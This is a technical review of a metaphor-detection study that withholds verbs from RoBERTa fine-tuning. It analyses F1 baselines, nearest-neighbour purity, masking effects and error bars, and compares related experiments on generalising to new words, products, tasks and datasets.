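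F1 = 2bq / (b + q).

With b = 1/2, this gives 0.5 for a coin flip (q = 1/2) and 0.667 for a system that always answers "metaphorical" (q = 1). Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derive the general rule that a classifier with no information maximises F1 by labelling everything positive. The held-out score of 0.672 is only 0.005 higher than the score for always answering "metaphorical".

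The model looks much better when measured by accuracy. On the held-out verbs, it labelled 432 of 600 instances correctly, or 72%, whereas giving every instance the same label would get 50%. It found 172 of the 300 metaphorical instances and wrongly labelled 40 of the 300 literal ones as metaphorical, for a precision of 0.811 and a recall of 0.573.

The model missed 128 metaphors and gave 40 false alarms. The head's cut-off seems too strict for these verbs, and loosening it might raise F1 without changing the vectors.

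Always choosing each verb's more common label would be right about 71% of the time for held-out verbs and 69% for exposed verbs. The model did slightly better than this on held-out verbs, without having seen any of their labels, and reached 83% on exposed verbs.

The model might still have guessed the usual label of a new verb from similar verbs in the training data. Results for the ten verbs whose labels are split nearly evenly would help to rule this out, because always choosing the more common label would be correct for only 52.5% of their instances. The paper does not report these results separately.

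### The cue and the word

Kurtyigit and colleagues distinguish between "learning the cue", meaning contextual patterns that transfer to new verbs, and "learning the word", meaning associations with particular verbs. They argue that the model does both, with context providing a base level of performance for any verb and what the model learns about a verb in fine-tuning adding to it. They base this mainly on the masking test, in which exposed verbs lost much of their advantage while the F1 for held-out verbs barely changed. The classifier that used only the verb was close to chance on held-out verbs.

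The central claim holds up, since the model classified 69.5% of held-out instances correctly without seeing the verb. However, the paper overstates the result when it says that masking makes performance on exposed verbs drop "to match" performance on held-out verbs. Masking shrank the F1 gap from 0.145 to 0.065, so nearly half of it remained, and shrank the accuracy gap from 11 points to 5.5.

The model apparently gets a little help from seeing a held-out verb, even though fine-tuning included no labels for it. With the verb masked, the model found more metaphors (195 instead of 172) but also mislabelled more literal uses (78 instead of 40). F1 rose slightly, but the number of correct answers fell from 432 to 417.

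Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023) found a clearer drop in performance on the same verb data in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*. They fine-tuned BERT with no target word shared between the training and test data. The model trained on complete sentences reached a macro-F1 of 0.738 (77.0% accuracy), the one trained on sentences with the target word masked reached 0.679 (73.2%), and the one trained on the target word alone reached 0.623 (67.0%). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so a model that always gives the same label can score at most 0.5.

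Since the masked model was trained on masked sentences, unfamiliarity with the mask cannot explain its lower score. Unfamiliarity might explain some of the loss for Kurtyigit and colleagues' model, which was fine-tuned on complete sentences. The word-only result is ambiguous. Its macro-F1 suggests that an unfamiliar word carries some information about the label, but always answering "literal" would have been right 68.5% of the time. Boisson and colleagues also used a single split for this dataset, so they could not check how much the scores depend on which words are in the test data.

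Masking may not hide the verb completely either. RoBERTa was pretrained to guess masked words, and in a phrase such as "we must ___ this into account" the missing verb is easy to guess. If the model guessed an exposed verb correctly, it could still use whatever it had memorised about that verb. That would explain why exposed verbs kept some of their advantage, although differences between the two sets of sentences could explain it too.

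Kurtyigit and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out which features of the context matter, so the model could still be relying on topic vocabulary instead of a clash between verb and object.

### Which labels the neighbours have

These are the results for the vectors themselves:

| Input | Purity, exposed | Purity, held-out | k-NN F1, exposed | k-NN F1, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
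| Complete sentence | 0.789 | 0.690 | 0.788 | 0.637 |
| Sentence with verb masked | 0.638 | 0.624 | 0.505 | 0.544 |

The held-out purity of 0.690 is the study's most direct evidence that label clusters extend to new verbs. With equal numbers of metaphorical and literal test instances, chance purity is 0.50 (the average of 26% and 74%). Purity exceeds chance by 0.19 for held-out verbs and by about 0.28 for exposed verbs, so held-out verbs have roughly two thirds as much label structure around them.

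Masking the verb narrows the purity gap from 0.099 to 0.014. Kurtyigit and colleagues infer that context gives both groups of verbs a shared geometric organisation, and that the verb's identity strengthens it.

The reference set may account for part of the original gap, because it contains other uses of every exposed verb but none of any held-out verb. If a share p of a verb's uses is metaphorical, an encoder that grouped vectors purely by verb would have an average purity of p² + (1 − p)² among that verb's uses, or 0.82 for a verb used metaphorically 90% of the time. Averaged over the 30 exposed verbs, its purity would be about 0.61, well above 0.50, even though it has no label clusters.

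Exposed verbs can therefore score higher because their own uses are available as neighbours. Masking would reduce this advantage too, because it hides the verb. The paper mentions no step that excludes neighbours with the same verb. Repeating the measurement without them would make the comparison between exposed and held-out verbs fairer. It would not lower the held-out score, which does not depend on such neighbours.

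### Why purity and the vote disagree

With the verb masked, purity for held-out verbs is 0.624, but the k-NN vote has an F1 of only 0.544. The gap is larger for exposed verbs, at 0.638 and 0.505. Kurtyigit and colleagues conclude that context alone keeps neighbours' labels fairly consistent, but that the verb's identity is needed to separate the two labels more sharply across the whole space.

The imbalance in the reference set could explain this more simply. Suppose that 45% of the neighbours of metaphorical instances are metaphorical, and 80% of the neighbours of literal instances are literal. Average purity is then (0.45 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.625, almost exactly the value for held-out verbs. In this example, the two kinds of instance clearly have different neighbourhoods, since metaphorical instances have more than twice as many metaphorical neighbours as literal instances do. But a typical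 metaphorical instance still has only four or five metaphorical neighbours out of ten, so the vote labels it literal.

If each neighbour's label were an independent draw with these probabilities, only 26% of metaphorical instances would have at least six metaphorical neighbours out of ten, and the F1 would be 0.41. Ten neighbours can also split five to five, and counting these ties as metaphorical would raise the F1 to 0.65. The reported score of 0.544 lies between these values, and the paper does not state how it breaks ties.

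The imbalance also lowers the F1 expected by chance. If the ten neighbours were drawn at random from the reference set, six or more would be metaphorical only about 2% of the time, and the F1 would be about 0.05. The k-NN F1 of 0.505 is therefore far better than random neighbours would give, although it looks like chance when compared with the paper's baseline of 0.5.

On the complete sentences, the k-NN vote has a held-out F1 of 0.637, lower than the 0.667 from always answering "metaphorical". The paper doesn't report the vote's precision or recall, and this F1 is compatible with any accuracy from about 46% to 73% on this test set. If most of the vote's errors are missed metaphors, as the imbalance suggests, its accuracy is near the top of that range.

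This is a familiar weakness of the method. *Under-bagging Nearest Neighbors for Imbalanced Classification* (2021) notes that k-NN favours the more common label because it relies on the local mix of labels. To correct this, it draws several random subsets of the common class, each about as large as the rare class, and combines the results. Drawing only one subset is simpler, but *Nearest Neighbor Classification based on Imbalanced Data* (2022) notes that this can discard important observations.

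In the example above, a balanced reference set would give metaphorical instances about 70% metaphorical neighbours and literal instances about 58% literal ones, provided that the mix of labels stays similar slightly further from each instance. The vote would then classify typical instances of both labels correctly. The head already had a comparable correction, because counting metaphorical examples three times gives them a total weight close to that of the literal ones. The paper describes no such weighting for the vote, so its comparison of the head with the k-NN probe is uneven.

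It would also help to have a score that needs no threshold, such as the probability that a randomly chosen metaphorical instance has more metaphorical neighbours than a randomly chosen literal one, with ties counted as half. If masking lowered this score only a little, the sharp drop in F1 would be mostly an effect of the voting rule. If the score fell close to one half, Kurtyigit and colleagues' explanation would be more convincing. Masking probably caused some real loss of separation in any case, since it also lowered purity.

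The masked results are also uncertain because the paper does not specify whether the training sentences were masked too. It says only that test instances went through the model in the same way as training instances. If the training sentences were masked, the comparison is between two sets of mask-token vectors. If only the test sentences were masked, their vectors may all be shifted in the same direction relative to the ordinary verb vectors, and their nearest neighbours would then depend partly on which training vectors happen to lie in that direction. A shift towards mostly literal vectors would cause missed metaphors of the kind that lower the vote's F1.

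### What pretraining contributed

Pretraining might already have placed metaphorical uses near one another. The study reports no purity for RoBERTa before fine-tuning, so even a purity of 0.690 does not establish that fine-tuning created the neighbourhoods.

There is good evidence that the pretrained encoder contains relevant information. Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022), in *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on its vectors. On a balanced version of the same verb data, the classifier was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 66.0% when it used vectors from a BERT with random weights. They split the data randomly rather than by verb, so even with the random-weight vectors a classifier could gain by memorising each verb's usual label. The extra 13 points presumably come from what RoBERTa had learned in pretraining.

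Kurtyigit and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached 83% on exposed verbs. The comparison with 78.9% is only rough because the test sets differ, but it suggests that much of the ability was available before fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether the vectors cluster by label, because a trained classifier can find information in vectors that are barely grouped that way.

The experiment lacks a comparison with the original RoBERTa. One would pass the same training and test sentences through that model, find the ten nearest neighbours in the same way, and calculate purity again. A held-out purity of 0.65 before fine-tuning would mean that fine-tuning had added little, while 0.50 would mean that nearly all the structure was new. The comparison should include standardised vectors for both encoders, so that RoBERTa's few dominant dimensions do not determine the result.

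Kurtyigit and colleagues examined pretraining indirectly, through word frequency. They reasoned that verbs that are more common in general text should have better representations, so they correlated each verb's estimated frequency with the model's F1 on that verb. The rank correlation was 0.420 for exposed verbs and −0.127 (p = 0.504) for held-out verbs. They conclude that frequency does not drive performance on new verbs.

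With only 30 verbs, a correlation of −0.127 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to +0.25. A strong positive relationship is unlikely, but a modest one in either direction is quite possible. The held-out verbs are also all common, since each occurs at least 20 times in a fairly small corpus. RoBERTa's pretraining data probably included each verb often enough for the model to form a good representation of it, in which case differences in frequency would matter little. Testing the role of pretraining this way would require rare verbs as well.

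F1 is hard to compare across verbs because it depends on how often each verb is metaphorical. Always answering "metaphorical" would score 0.95 on a verb that is 90% metaphorical and 0.18 on one that is 10% metaphorical. Differences in these proportions could therefore hide a relationship between F1 and frequency, or create a false one. Frequency is also at best a rough substitute for what the encoder learned about a verb, so even if the correlation were exactly zero, all the held-out structure could still come from pretraining.

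### Related verbs and shared sentences

A held-out verb may have close relatives in the fine-tuning data. The verbs that Kurtyigit and colleagues withheld include "go", "look", "bring" and "reduce", while the exposed verbs include "come", "see", "take" and "cut". The encoder could place "reduce" correctly because that verb behaves like "cut", without having learned anything that applies to metaphor in general.

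*Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) found that classifiers trained to detect hypernyms (words for broader categories) lost little accuracy when the training and test vocabularies did not overlap. It suggests that the classifiers may have learned regions of the vector space instead of individual words. For example, "device" was in the training data and the similar word "appliance" was in the test data, and both often serve as broader categories. If so, the label structure extends to new words, but perhaps only to those near a labelled word.

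In *An analysis of language models for metaphor recognition*, Neidlein, Wiesenbach and Markert (2020) looked for such an effect in metaphor detection, using nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the VU Amsterdam corpus. A fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 0.726 on test words that occurred in training, 0.561 on new words with a synonym in training, and 0.479 on new words without one.

The difference between the two groups of new words is not clear evidence that synonyms help, because the groups contain different shares of metaphors. About 22% of the new words with a known synonym are metaphorical, compared with 9% of those without. Always answering "metaphorical" would give an F1 of 0.36 on the first group and 0.16 on the second, and BERT's F1 is further above that baseline for words without a synonym. Its accuracy, however, was 3.5 points better than always answering "literal" for words with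 a synonym, and only 0.2 points better for words without one. Synonyms may well help, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

In the same study, BERT's F1 on new word forms was 0.605 if training included another inflection of the word, such as a different tense, and 0.487 if it included no related form. The share of metaphors differs between these two groups as well. Kurtyigit and colleagues withheld all forms of each verb together, so at least their model could not learn from other inflections of the test verbs. Withholding groups of related verbs, such as all common verbs of motion, would be a harder test.

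Some evaluation sentences also overlap with the training data. *A Report on the 2020 VUA and TOEFL Metaphor Detection Shared Task* (Leong, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard split, which assigns 90 texts to training and 27 others to testing. Kurtyigit and colleagues took the held-out instances from the training texts and the exposed instances from the test texts. The encoder therefore saw the texts containing the held-out instances during fine-tuning, but not the texts containing the exposed instances.

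The model often even saw a withheld verb's sentence during training. For example, the corpus includes "He finds it hard to communicate with people", in which "finds" is metaphorical and "communicate" is literal. Removing the instance of "find" from the training data still leaves the sentence there as an instance of "communicate".

The encoder has already adapted to the topics and style of the texts containing the held-out verbs, which probably raises its accuracy on them. If so, withholding a verb lowers accuracy by more than the 11 points measured. The effect of shared texts on purity is harder to predict. Two verbs in the same sentence may have similar vectors because they share a context, which raises purity if their labels agree and lowers it if they differ, as with "finds" and "communicate". Excluding neighbours from the same text would remove this effect on purity, and taking the held-out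 instances from the 27 test texts would remove the advantage in accuracy.

### Thirty verbs and one run

The paper gives no confidence intervals for the main results. Any such interval must account for the dependence between uses of the same verb. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for test questions that come in related groups. The formula adds the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same group, so the standard error is larger when answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the usual one.

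For groups of equal size m, in which the results have an average correlation r, the usual standard error grows by a factor of roughly

√(1 + (m − 1)r).

If r were 0.1, the factor would be 1.7 for the held-out verbs, with 20 instances each, and 1.4 for the exposed verbs, with ten. The 95% interval for held-out accuracy would then be about 66% to 78%, still well above chance. The interval for the 11-point gap would be about 2 to 20 points. The 5.5-point gap that remains after masking would have an interval of about −4 to 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance. This value of r is an assumption, but the real one could be calculated from the instance-level predictions.

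Thirty groups are few even for a clustered standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the normal approximation for small test sets, including those with grouped questions, and also tests a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups. Another option is a bootstrap that draws whole verbs with replacement and recalculates the result each time. The software library *evalci* (2026) provides this kind of resampling. For the masking test, the calculation should compare the answers to the complete and masked versions of each instance, because the two versions differ only in the masking.

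Purity has the same problem. If the standard deviation between verbs is 0.2, as assumed earlier, the gap of 0.099 between exposed and held-out verbs would have a standard error of at least 0.05, so it might be due to the choice of verbs. Held-out purity would still be clearly above 0.50.

All the held-out results come from a single fine-tuning run. Kurtyigit and colleagues first trained ten models on the complete training data, each with a different random seed (the number that determines the initial head and the order of the examples). The F1 scores ranged only from 0.706 to 0.734. They chose a seed with a median score and used it for the experiment with withheld verbs. (The paper lists the same precision, recall and F1 for this seed on the validation data and on the standard test data, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.)

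Models that score similarly on familiar data can behave differently on new kinds of data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard development data, accuracy always fell between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

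The metaphor models also show signs of hidden variation. Recall ranged from 0.667 to 0.763 across the ten seeds, although F1 barely changed. When Kurtyigit and colleagues removed the 30 verbs and retrained with the same seed, recall on the standard test data fell from 0.755 to 0.663 and precision rose from 0.681 to 0.754. The cut-off between literal and metaphorical evidently moves from run to run, so the number of missed metaphors among held-out verbs might be quite different with another seed.

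### A fairer way to withhold items

The exposed and held-out groups contain different verbs, so some of the difference between them may have nothing to do with fine-tuning. "Go" and "make" could be harder than "decide" and "write". A better design would use every verb in both roles, by fine-tuning the encoder once with the verb's labels and once without them, then testing both versions on the same sentences. The verb's inherent difficulty would then affect both scores.

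Uduehi and Bunescu (2024), in *An Expectation-Realization Model for Metaphor Detection*, came close to this with two other datasets. They divided each dataset into ten parts with no target words in common, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as test data. They did the same with ten random parts and averaged the results over five seeds. A RoBERTa model similar to Kurtyigit and colleagues' scored as follows:

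| Dataset | F1, random parts | F1, parts with separate words |
|---|---|---|
| TroFi | 0.710 | 0.628 |
| LCC | 0.850 | 0.816 |

On TroFi, always answering "metaphorical" would give an F1 of 0.61, so a score of 0.628 again looks close to worthless. The precision and recall imply that accuracy fell from about 74% to 64%, which is still above the 56.5% from always answering "literal". Uduehi and Bunescu attribute the smaller drop on LCC to its more varied target words, whereas TroFi contains only 50 different verbs. That fits the theoretical expectation that the number of distinct items limits how well label structure extends, although the two datasets also differ in their texts and annotation. Uduehi and Bunescu did not measure neighbourhoods, so their results concern only the whole system's predictions.

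Kurtyigit and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for validation and kept the version of the model with the highest F1 on it. They do not mention separating these instances by verb, so most of them probably involve verbs that the model was also trained on. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* found that tuning a model with such an overlap rewards memorisation and lowers the model's score on new words, so it used separate vocabularies for training, validation and testing. Kurtyigit and colleagues might have selected a model that does better on the held-out verbs if they had used a third group of verbs for validation.

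Kurtyigit and colleagues list two limits to their results. They tested only one standard encoder, and more elaborate metaphor systems or models that generate text may behave differently. They also studied only English verbs. For future work, they suggest studying other languages and parts of speech, and using datasets that give researchers closer control over the relation between a verb and its object.

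## Experiments that withhold other things: new words, sentences, topics and datasets

The metaphor experiment withheld the labels of verbs that RoBERTa had learned well in pretraining. Other experiments use words that are new to the model, or withhold something larger than a word, such as a sentence, a kind of product or a whole dataset. Most of these experiments study models that differ from a fine-tuned encoder with a classifier head, and several leave the model frozen.

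### Teaching BERT a new word

BERT's vocabulary has some spare entries that never occur in its pretraining text. Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, used pairs of these as new words. They gave BERT-large one sentence for each, such as "A w1 needs two people" for a noun and "She w2 at the group" for a verb. They trained only the two words' embeddings (the vectors the model looks up before processing any context) until BERT could fill each word into its sentence. They then tested whether, in new sentences with a gap, BERT gave the word of the right category a higher probability than the other word.

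In *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) adapted this experiment and tracked the embeddings in a two-dimensional PCA projection. During training, the new words moved towards known words of the same category. Such a plot is weak evidence. In a better test, they picked random points from each category's region of the plot, converted them back into full-sized embeddings, and gave these to BERT as new words without any training. Chance is 50% in both experiments.

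| Categories | Accuracy (%), embedding trained on one sentence | Accuracy (%), embedding drawn from the category's region |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb | 88.1 | 81 |
| Verb, adjective | 87.3 | 70 |
| Noun, adjective | 83.1 | 80 |
| Verb, adverb | 78.7 | 87 |
| Adjective, adverb | 71.2 | 93 |
| Noun, adverb | 67.3 | 89 |

Kim and Smolensky had raised the possibility that a new word in their own experiment could succeed by landing beside one known noun and behaving like it, even if BERT had no region for nouns in general. The second column shows that randomly chosen points also work, so BERT does seem to have such regions. The three pairs with adverbs were the hardest for trained words and the easiest for randomly drawn ones, so BERT apparently has a good region for adverbs that a word trained on one sentence often fails to reach. The drawn words all lie on one plane, though, so they lack the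 other variation of real words.

Learning was also slow. The trained words took an average of 51 passes over their sentences, even with learning rates as high as 5. People normally fine-tune BERT with rates far below 0.001.

These experiments keep the encoder fixed while the new word's representation moves into place. With a held-out verb, fine-tuning changes the encoder, and the unlabelled verb's representation shifts as a result. The categories in these experiments also come from pretraining, not from human labels. The results make it plausible that a region formed by known words can work for new ones, but they don't show whether fine-tuning creates such regions for a new label.

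### Moving in the right direction is not arriving

*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) reports similar movement for singular and plural. The experimenters again trained only the new nouns' embeddings, and used either a sentence or an image to show whether each noun was singular or plural. They measured movement along the direction that separates real singular nouns from real plural ones. With sentences, new singular nouns moved by 0.088 on average and new plural nouns by −0.051. With images, the new nouns moved further. If the average singular noun and the average plural noun are far apart, the new nouns may have moved the right way and still be far from either group.

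In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) added new French nouns to two small models that predict the next word, an LSTM (an older type of network) and a 12-layer decoder. They made each noun by averaging the embeddings of two similar nouns of opposite gender, such as "bague" (ring) and "bracelet". After one update to the embeddings, based on one or two sentences with "le" or "la", both models chose matching adjectives in new sentences, though they remained less accurate for feminine nouns even after ten examples. However, the update could change every word's embedding, and in the decoder it changed the embedding of "le" even when "le" was absent from the examples, so the new noun's own position may not account for the whole effect.

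A word whose embedding was never trained has no useful position. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), new nouns with untrained embeddings had almost identical vectors inside a transformer, with an average cosine of 0.999 between them, compared with 0.728 between trained nouns. Giving the new nouns the embeddings of trained ones lowered their average to 0.735, so the lack of training had made their vectors nearly identical.

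The average cosine similarity between a new noun and a trained noun was 0.821, higher than between two trained nouns. By similarity alone, the meaningless new nouns would seem to fit the noun cluster better than real nouns do. Common held-out verbs such as "go" don't have this problem because pretraining has given them distinct embeddings. A very rare verb might have it, and its purity could then be high or low for reasons unrelated to the label.

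### Pairs of words, and names

Levy and colleagues reported lexical memorization in 2015 in research on relations between words. *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset for judging whether one word names a kind of another, describes this fault as learning "an independent property of a single concept" instead of the relation. These studies used fixed word vectors, so they had no encoder to fine-tune.

Linear classifiers cannot avoid this fault. If the input is the difference between two word vectors, y − x, the score is w·(y − x) = w·y − w·x. The classifier can learn that "animal" is a typical second word and "dog" a typical first word, but no term in the score depends on both words, so it cannot learn whether they belong together. The same is true if the input is the two vectors side by side.

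*Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) tested relation classifiers with separate training and test vocabularies, and gradually added random word pairs to the test data, up to five times its original size. Precision fell quickly, partly because adding unrelated pairs lowers precision even if the classifier's rate of false alarms stays the same. For example, a classifier that finds 80 real pairs and wrongly accepts 20 others has a precision of 80%. If 500 random pairs are added and it wrongly accepts one in ten of them, its precision falls to 80/150, or 53%. Including random pairs in the training data made the classifiers more precise, but they then missed many more real pairs.

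Separating the vocabularies also has drawbacks. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, it reduced the dataset from 70,679 pairs to 28,295, because any pair with one word on each side of the split had to be removed. A lower score on new words may therefore partly reflect less training data. The same paper argues that it is legitimate to use knowledge of how often a word names a broader category, since in practice at least one of the words is often familiar. Vu and Shwartz add that a classifier can still memorise regions of the vector space, but for label clusters the question is whether those regions extend to new items.

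A verb's vector in a sentence is less restricted than a pair of fixed vectors, because the encoder has already combined the verb with its object. Idioms would be a good further test. Many have both literal and figurative uses, so an experimenter could withhold whole idioms in the same way as verbs.

For names, the result depends on what the model has to predict. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, fine-tuned the decoder Llama 3.1 8B to match biomedical terms with their standard identifiers, using 200 pairs from each of three terminologies. On terms outside the training data, accuracy improved by 13.9% for genes and hardly at all for the other two. Gene symbols resemble the names they stand for (TP53 stands for "tumor protein p53"), and the symbols and names had similar vectors in Llama. The other terminologies use arbitrary codes, such as HP:0001337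 for tremor, and the vectors of these codes were not close to those of their terms.

The failures are unsurprising, because nobody could work out an arbitrary code from other codes. The gene result is the better comparison for "metaphorical", a label that many verbs share for a common reason. But the model could already name the gene for 73.7% of proteins before fine-tuning, and it had probably seen many of the "new" pairs in pretraining. Fine-tuning may have made existing knowledge easier to retrieve.

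### Familiar words in new combinations

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, withheld combinations of words while keeping every word in training. They invented a language in which any of 50 M words is always followed by one of 50 N words, and any of 50 P words by one of 50 Q words. They trained small decoders from scratch on some of the possible pairs. They also gave the model artificial words whose embeddings lay on the line between the average M embedding and the average P embedding.

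Early in training, the model predicted N words from points near the M end and Q words from points near the P end, and its predictions changed smoothly in between. The largest model, with 128 numbers per embedding, showed this pattern by step 300. By step 76,000 the pattern had weakened, and later the model no longer predicted N words even from the exact centre of the M words. In the smallest model, with eight numbers per embedding, the pattern lasted until training ended at step 5,000.

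Wang and colleagues conclude that long training destroys the regions and leaves only the positions of known words meaningful, which may be too strong. In 128 dimensions, the average of 50 scattered points can be far from all of them, so a failure at the centre does not imply a failure near a real word. The largest model also still gave fairly high probability to the right category in withheld combinations, though less than before. The pattern is still a reason to test held-out verbs at several stages of fine-tuning, since the stage with the best score on exposed verbs may be too late for held-out ones.

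### A new sentence, and a leak through preprocessing

Liu, Ou and colleagues (*ParaGeo*, 2026) tested whether a way of speaking has a similar representation when the words change. They had GLM-4-Voice, a nine-billion-parameter decoder for speech, say eight sentences in 80 ways, such as "high pitch" or "hesitant tone". They played the recordings back to the same frozen model and averaged its internal vectors over each recording. They kept 590 recordings after discarding faulty ones.

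For each sentence in turn, they calculated a centroid for each of the 80 labels from the other seven sentences, then gave each recording of the remaining sentence the label of the nearest centroid by cosine. This gave the right label for 69 recordings (11.7%), compared with 1.25% for uniform guessing. After they reduced the vectors to 16 dimensions, it was right for 56 (9.5%), and none of 1,000 random shuffles of the labels did as well.

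The labels partly explain the low accuracy. "Stress on 'must'", "emphasis on 'must'" and "heavy stress on 'must'" count as three separate labels, and none of the eight sentences contains "must". Liu and colleagues also did not have listeners check whether the model had followed each request.

A more serious problem, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the preprocessing used the held-out sentence. They subtracted the average vector for each sentence from the vector of every recording of it, even when that sentence was held out, which affects both scores. They also used all eight sentences to choose the 16 dimensions, which affects only the 9.5% score.

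Neither step uses the labels of the held-out sentence, but subtracting the verb's average can still improve accuracy a great deal. Suppose a held-out verb's vectors vary along one line, with metaphorical uses at 4 and literal uses at 2, while those of the exposed verbs lie at 1 and −1, with the cut-off at 0. Every use of the held-out verb is then classified as metaphorical, so if half of them are literal, accuracy is 50%. Subtracting the verb's average of 3 moves its uses to 1 and −1, and accuracy rises to 100%. A system that has only one sentence containing a new verb has no such average to subtract.

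The correction also depends on the mix of labels. If 90% of the verb's uses are metaphorical, its average is 3.8 and the metaphorical uses end up at 0.2, so a little random variation would push many of them across the cut-off.

The same leak occurs whenever held-out items are used to compute standard deviations or principal components, or to choose the layer or the value of k. The test then no longer shows what would happen with an item that arrives later.

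Preprocessing that uses the held-out labels is worse, because it can produce a good score from noise. Suppose the labels of 20 test uses are random, and each of 768 dimensions predicts yes or no at random for each use. Each dimension has about a 2% chance of matching at least 15 of the 20 labels, so about 16 of the 768 will do so. An experimenter who picks the best dimension on the test data can then report an accuracy of 75% or more, even though the labels are random.

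### New products and new visual tasks

Two studies from 2026 did train their models on the labels in question, then measured neighbours or clusters. Both used contrastive learning, which directly pulls items with the same label together and pushes others apart.

In *CIM-Embed*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model that turns a product's image, its text and an instruction into one vector. The instruction can specify how to group products. A red cup belongs with other red cups if the grouping is by colour, but may belong with blue cups of the same material if it is by material. They tested the model on 5,373 products from 50 categories excluded from training. They grouped the vectors with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups to be set in advance.

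The resulting clusters matched the correct groups with an adjusted Rand index of 0.22 before training and 0.92 after, where 0 is chance. The V-measure, which runs from 0 to 100 and is not corrected for chance, rose from 50.9 to 95.0. Xu and colleagues had used the test labels to choose HDBSCAN's settings, but this did not inflate the V-measure, which was 95.2 when they chose the settings on some of the categories and scored the others.

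This design closely resembles withholding verbs, since the products are new but many of their labels, such as colours, are presumably familiar. But product titles often state the colour or material, so the model may partly be grouping products by words it saw in training. The experiment also ran HDBSCAN only on the new products, so it shows that new products with the same label cluster together, but not that they join the training products' clusters.

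Training also lowered the V-measure for grouping the same products by category from 89.3 to 75.5, unless the training included general grouping tasks.

Muth, Marinov and Reiß (2026), in *Probing Intrinsic Medical Task Relationships*, withheld some labels entirely from training. Each input is a pair of medical images, such as a scan and a rotated copy, and the label combines the dataset and the task that turns the first image into the second. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on some of the tasks and datasets. Then they labelled new pairs by their nearest neighbours in a reference set that included labelled examples of the unseen tasks. For comparison, they trained the same type of network on the same images without task labels, using the SimCLR method.

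| Withheld from training | F1 (%), without task labels | F1 (%), with task labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tasks nor datasets | 75.1 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Datasets | 82.1 | 92.7 | 10.6 |
| Tasks | 84.0 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| Tasks and datasets | 93.3 | 95.7 | 2.4 |

Scores for withheld material look higher mainly because there are fewer alternatives to confuse, so the gains from training are more informative than the scores themselves. Training on task labels helped as much with new datasets as with familiar ones, but much less with new tasks. High starting scores leave less room for improvement, though that explains only part of the difference. On familiar datasets, training on the labels closed 41% of the gap to a perfect score for tasks seen in training and 12% for unseen tasks.

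The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because the SimCLR network processed the two images separately and the other network processed them together. The small gain for new tasks is still consistent with the theory of new classes, which guarantees little when there are few training classes. Held-out verbs have labels that were used in training, so testing on them is closer to testing on the new datasets.

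### New datasets, and scores below chance

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, asked whether language models represent the difference between correct and incorrect answers in the same way across datasets. They used 11 frozen decoders and took the vector at the last token of each answer to questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. They kept all answers to a question on the same side of each split, and fitted all preprocessing on the training part only. Within this dataset, k-NN and comparing a vector with two centroids each worked about as well as a trained linear probe.

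The transfer tests applied a linear probe trained on TruthfulQA to other datasets. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing would give 0.5. For the six models with complete results, AUC was 0.73 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 to 0.76 on FEVER, a collection of factual claims. On HaluEval, which contains made-up answers, it was 0.18 to 0.33 for five models and 0.47 for the sixth.

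A score far below chance requires the vectors to be related to the label, because unrelated vectors would score about 0.5. The probe gives each vector x the score w·x. AUC falls below 0.5 when correct answers tend to get lower scores than incorrect ones, which happens when the difference between their means points partly against w. For example, suppose correct answers in the first dataset are at (1, 0) and incorrect ones at (−1, 0), so that w is (1, 0). In the second dataset, suppose correct answers are at (−1, 3) and incorrect ones at (1, −3). The two groups are further apart than in the first dataset, but the probe scores every incorrect answer above every correct one. A k-NN probe that used the first dataset as its reference set would also get every label wrong.

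A new probe that Cho and colleagues trained on HaluEval had an AUC of about 0.99, so the two groups were well separated there. Its direction was almost at right angles to the old probe's (absolute cosine 0.08), and the paper attributes the failure to this mismatch.

A right angle alone would give chance, not 0.18. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the difference between the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.99 corresponds to a d of 3.3. If the vectors varied equally in every direction, a probe at a cosine of −0.08 to the best one would have a d of −0.26 and an AUC of 0.43. An AUC of 0.18 requires a d of −1.3. The vectors must therefore vary much less along the old direction than along the new one, or the two groups must differ in some further way that the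 angle between the probes does not capture.

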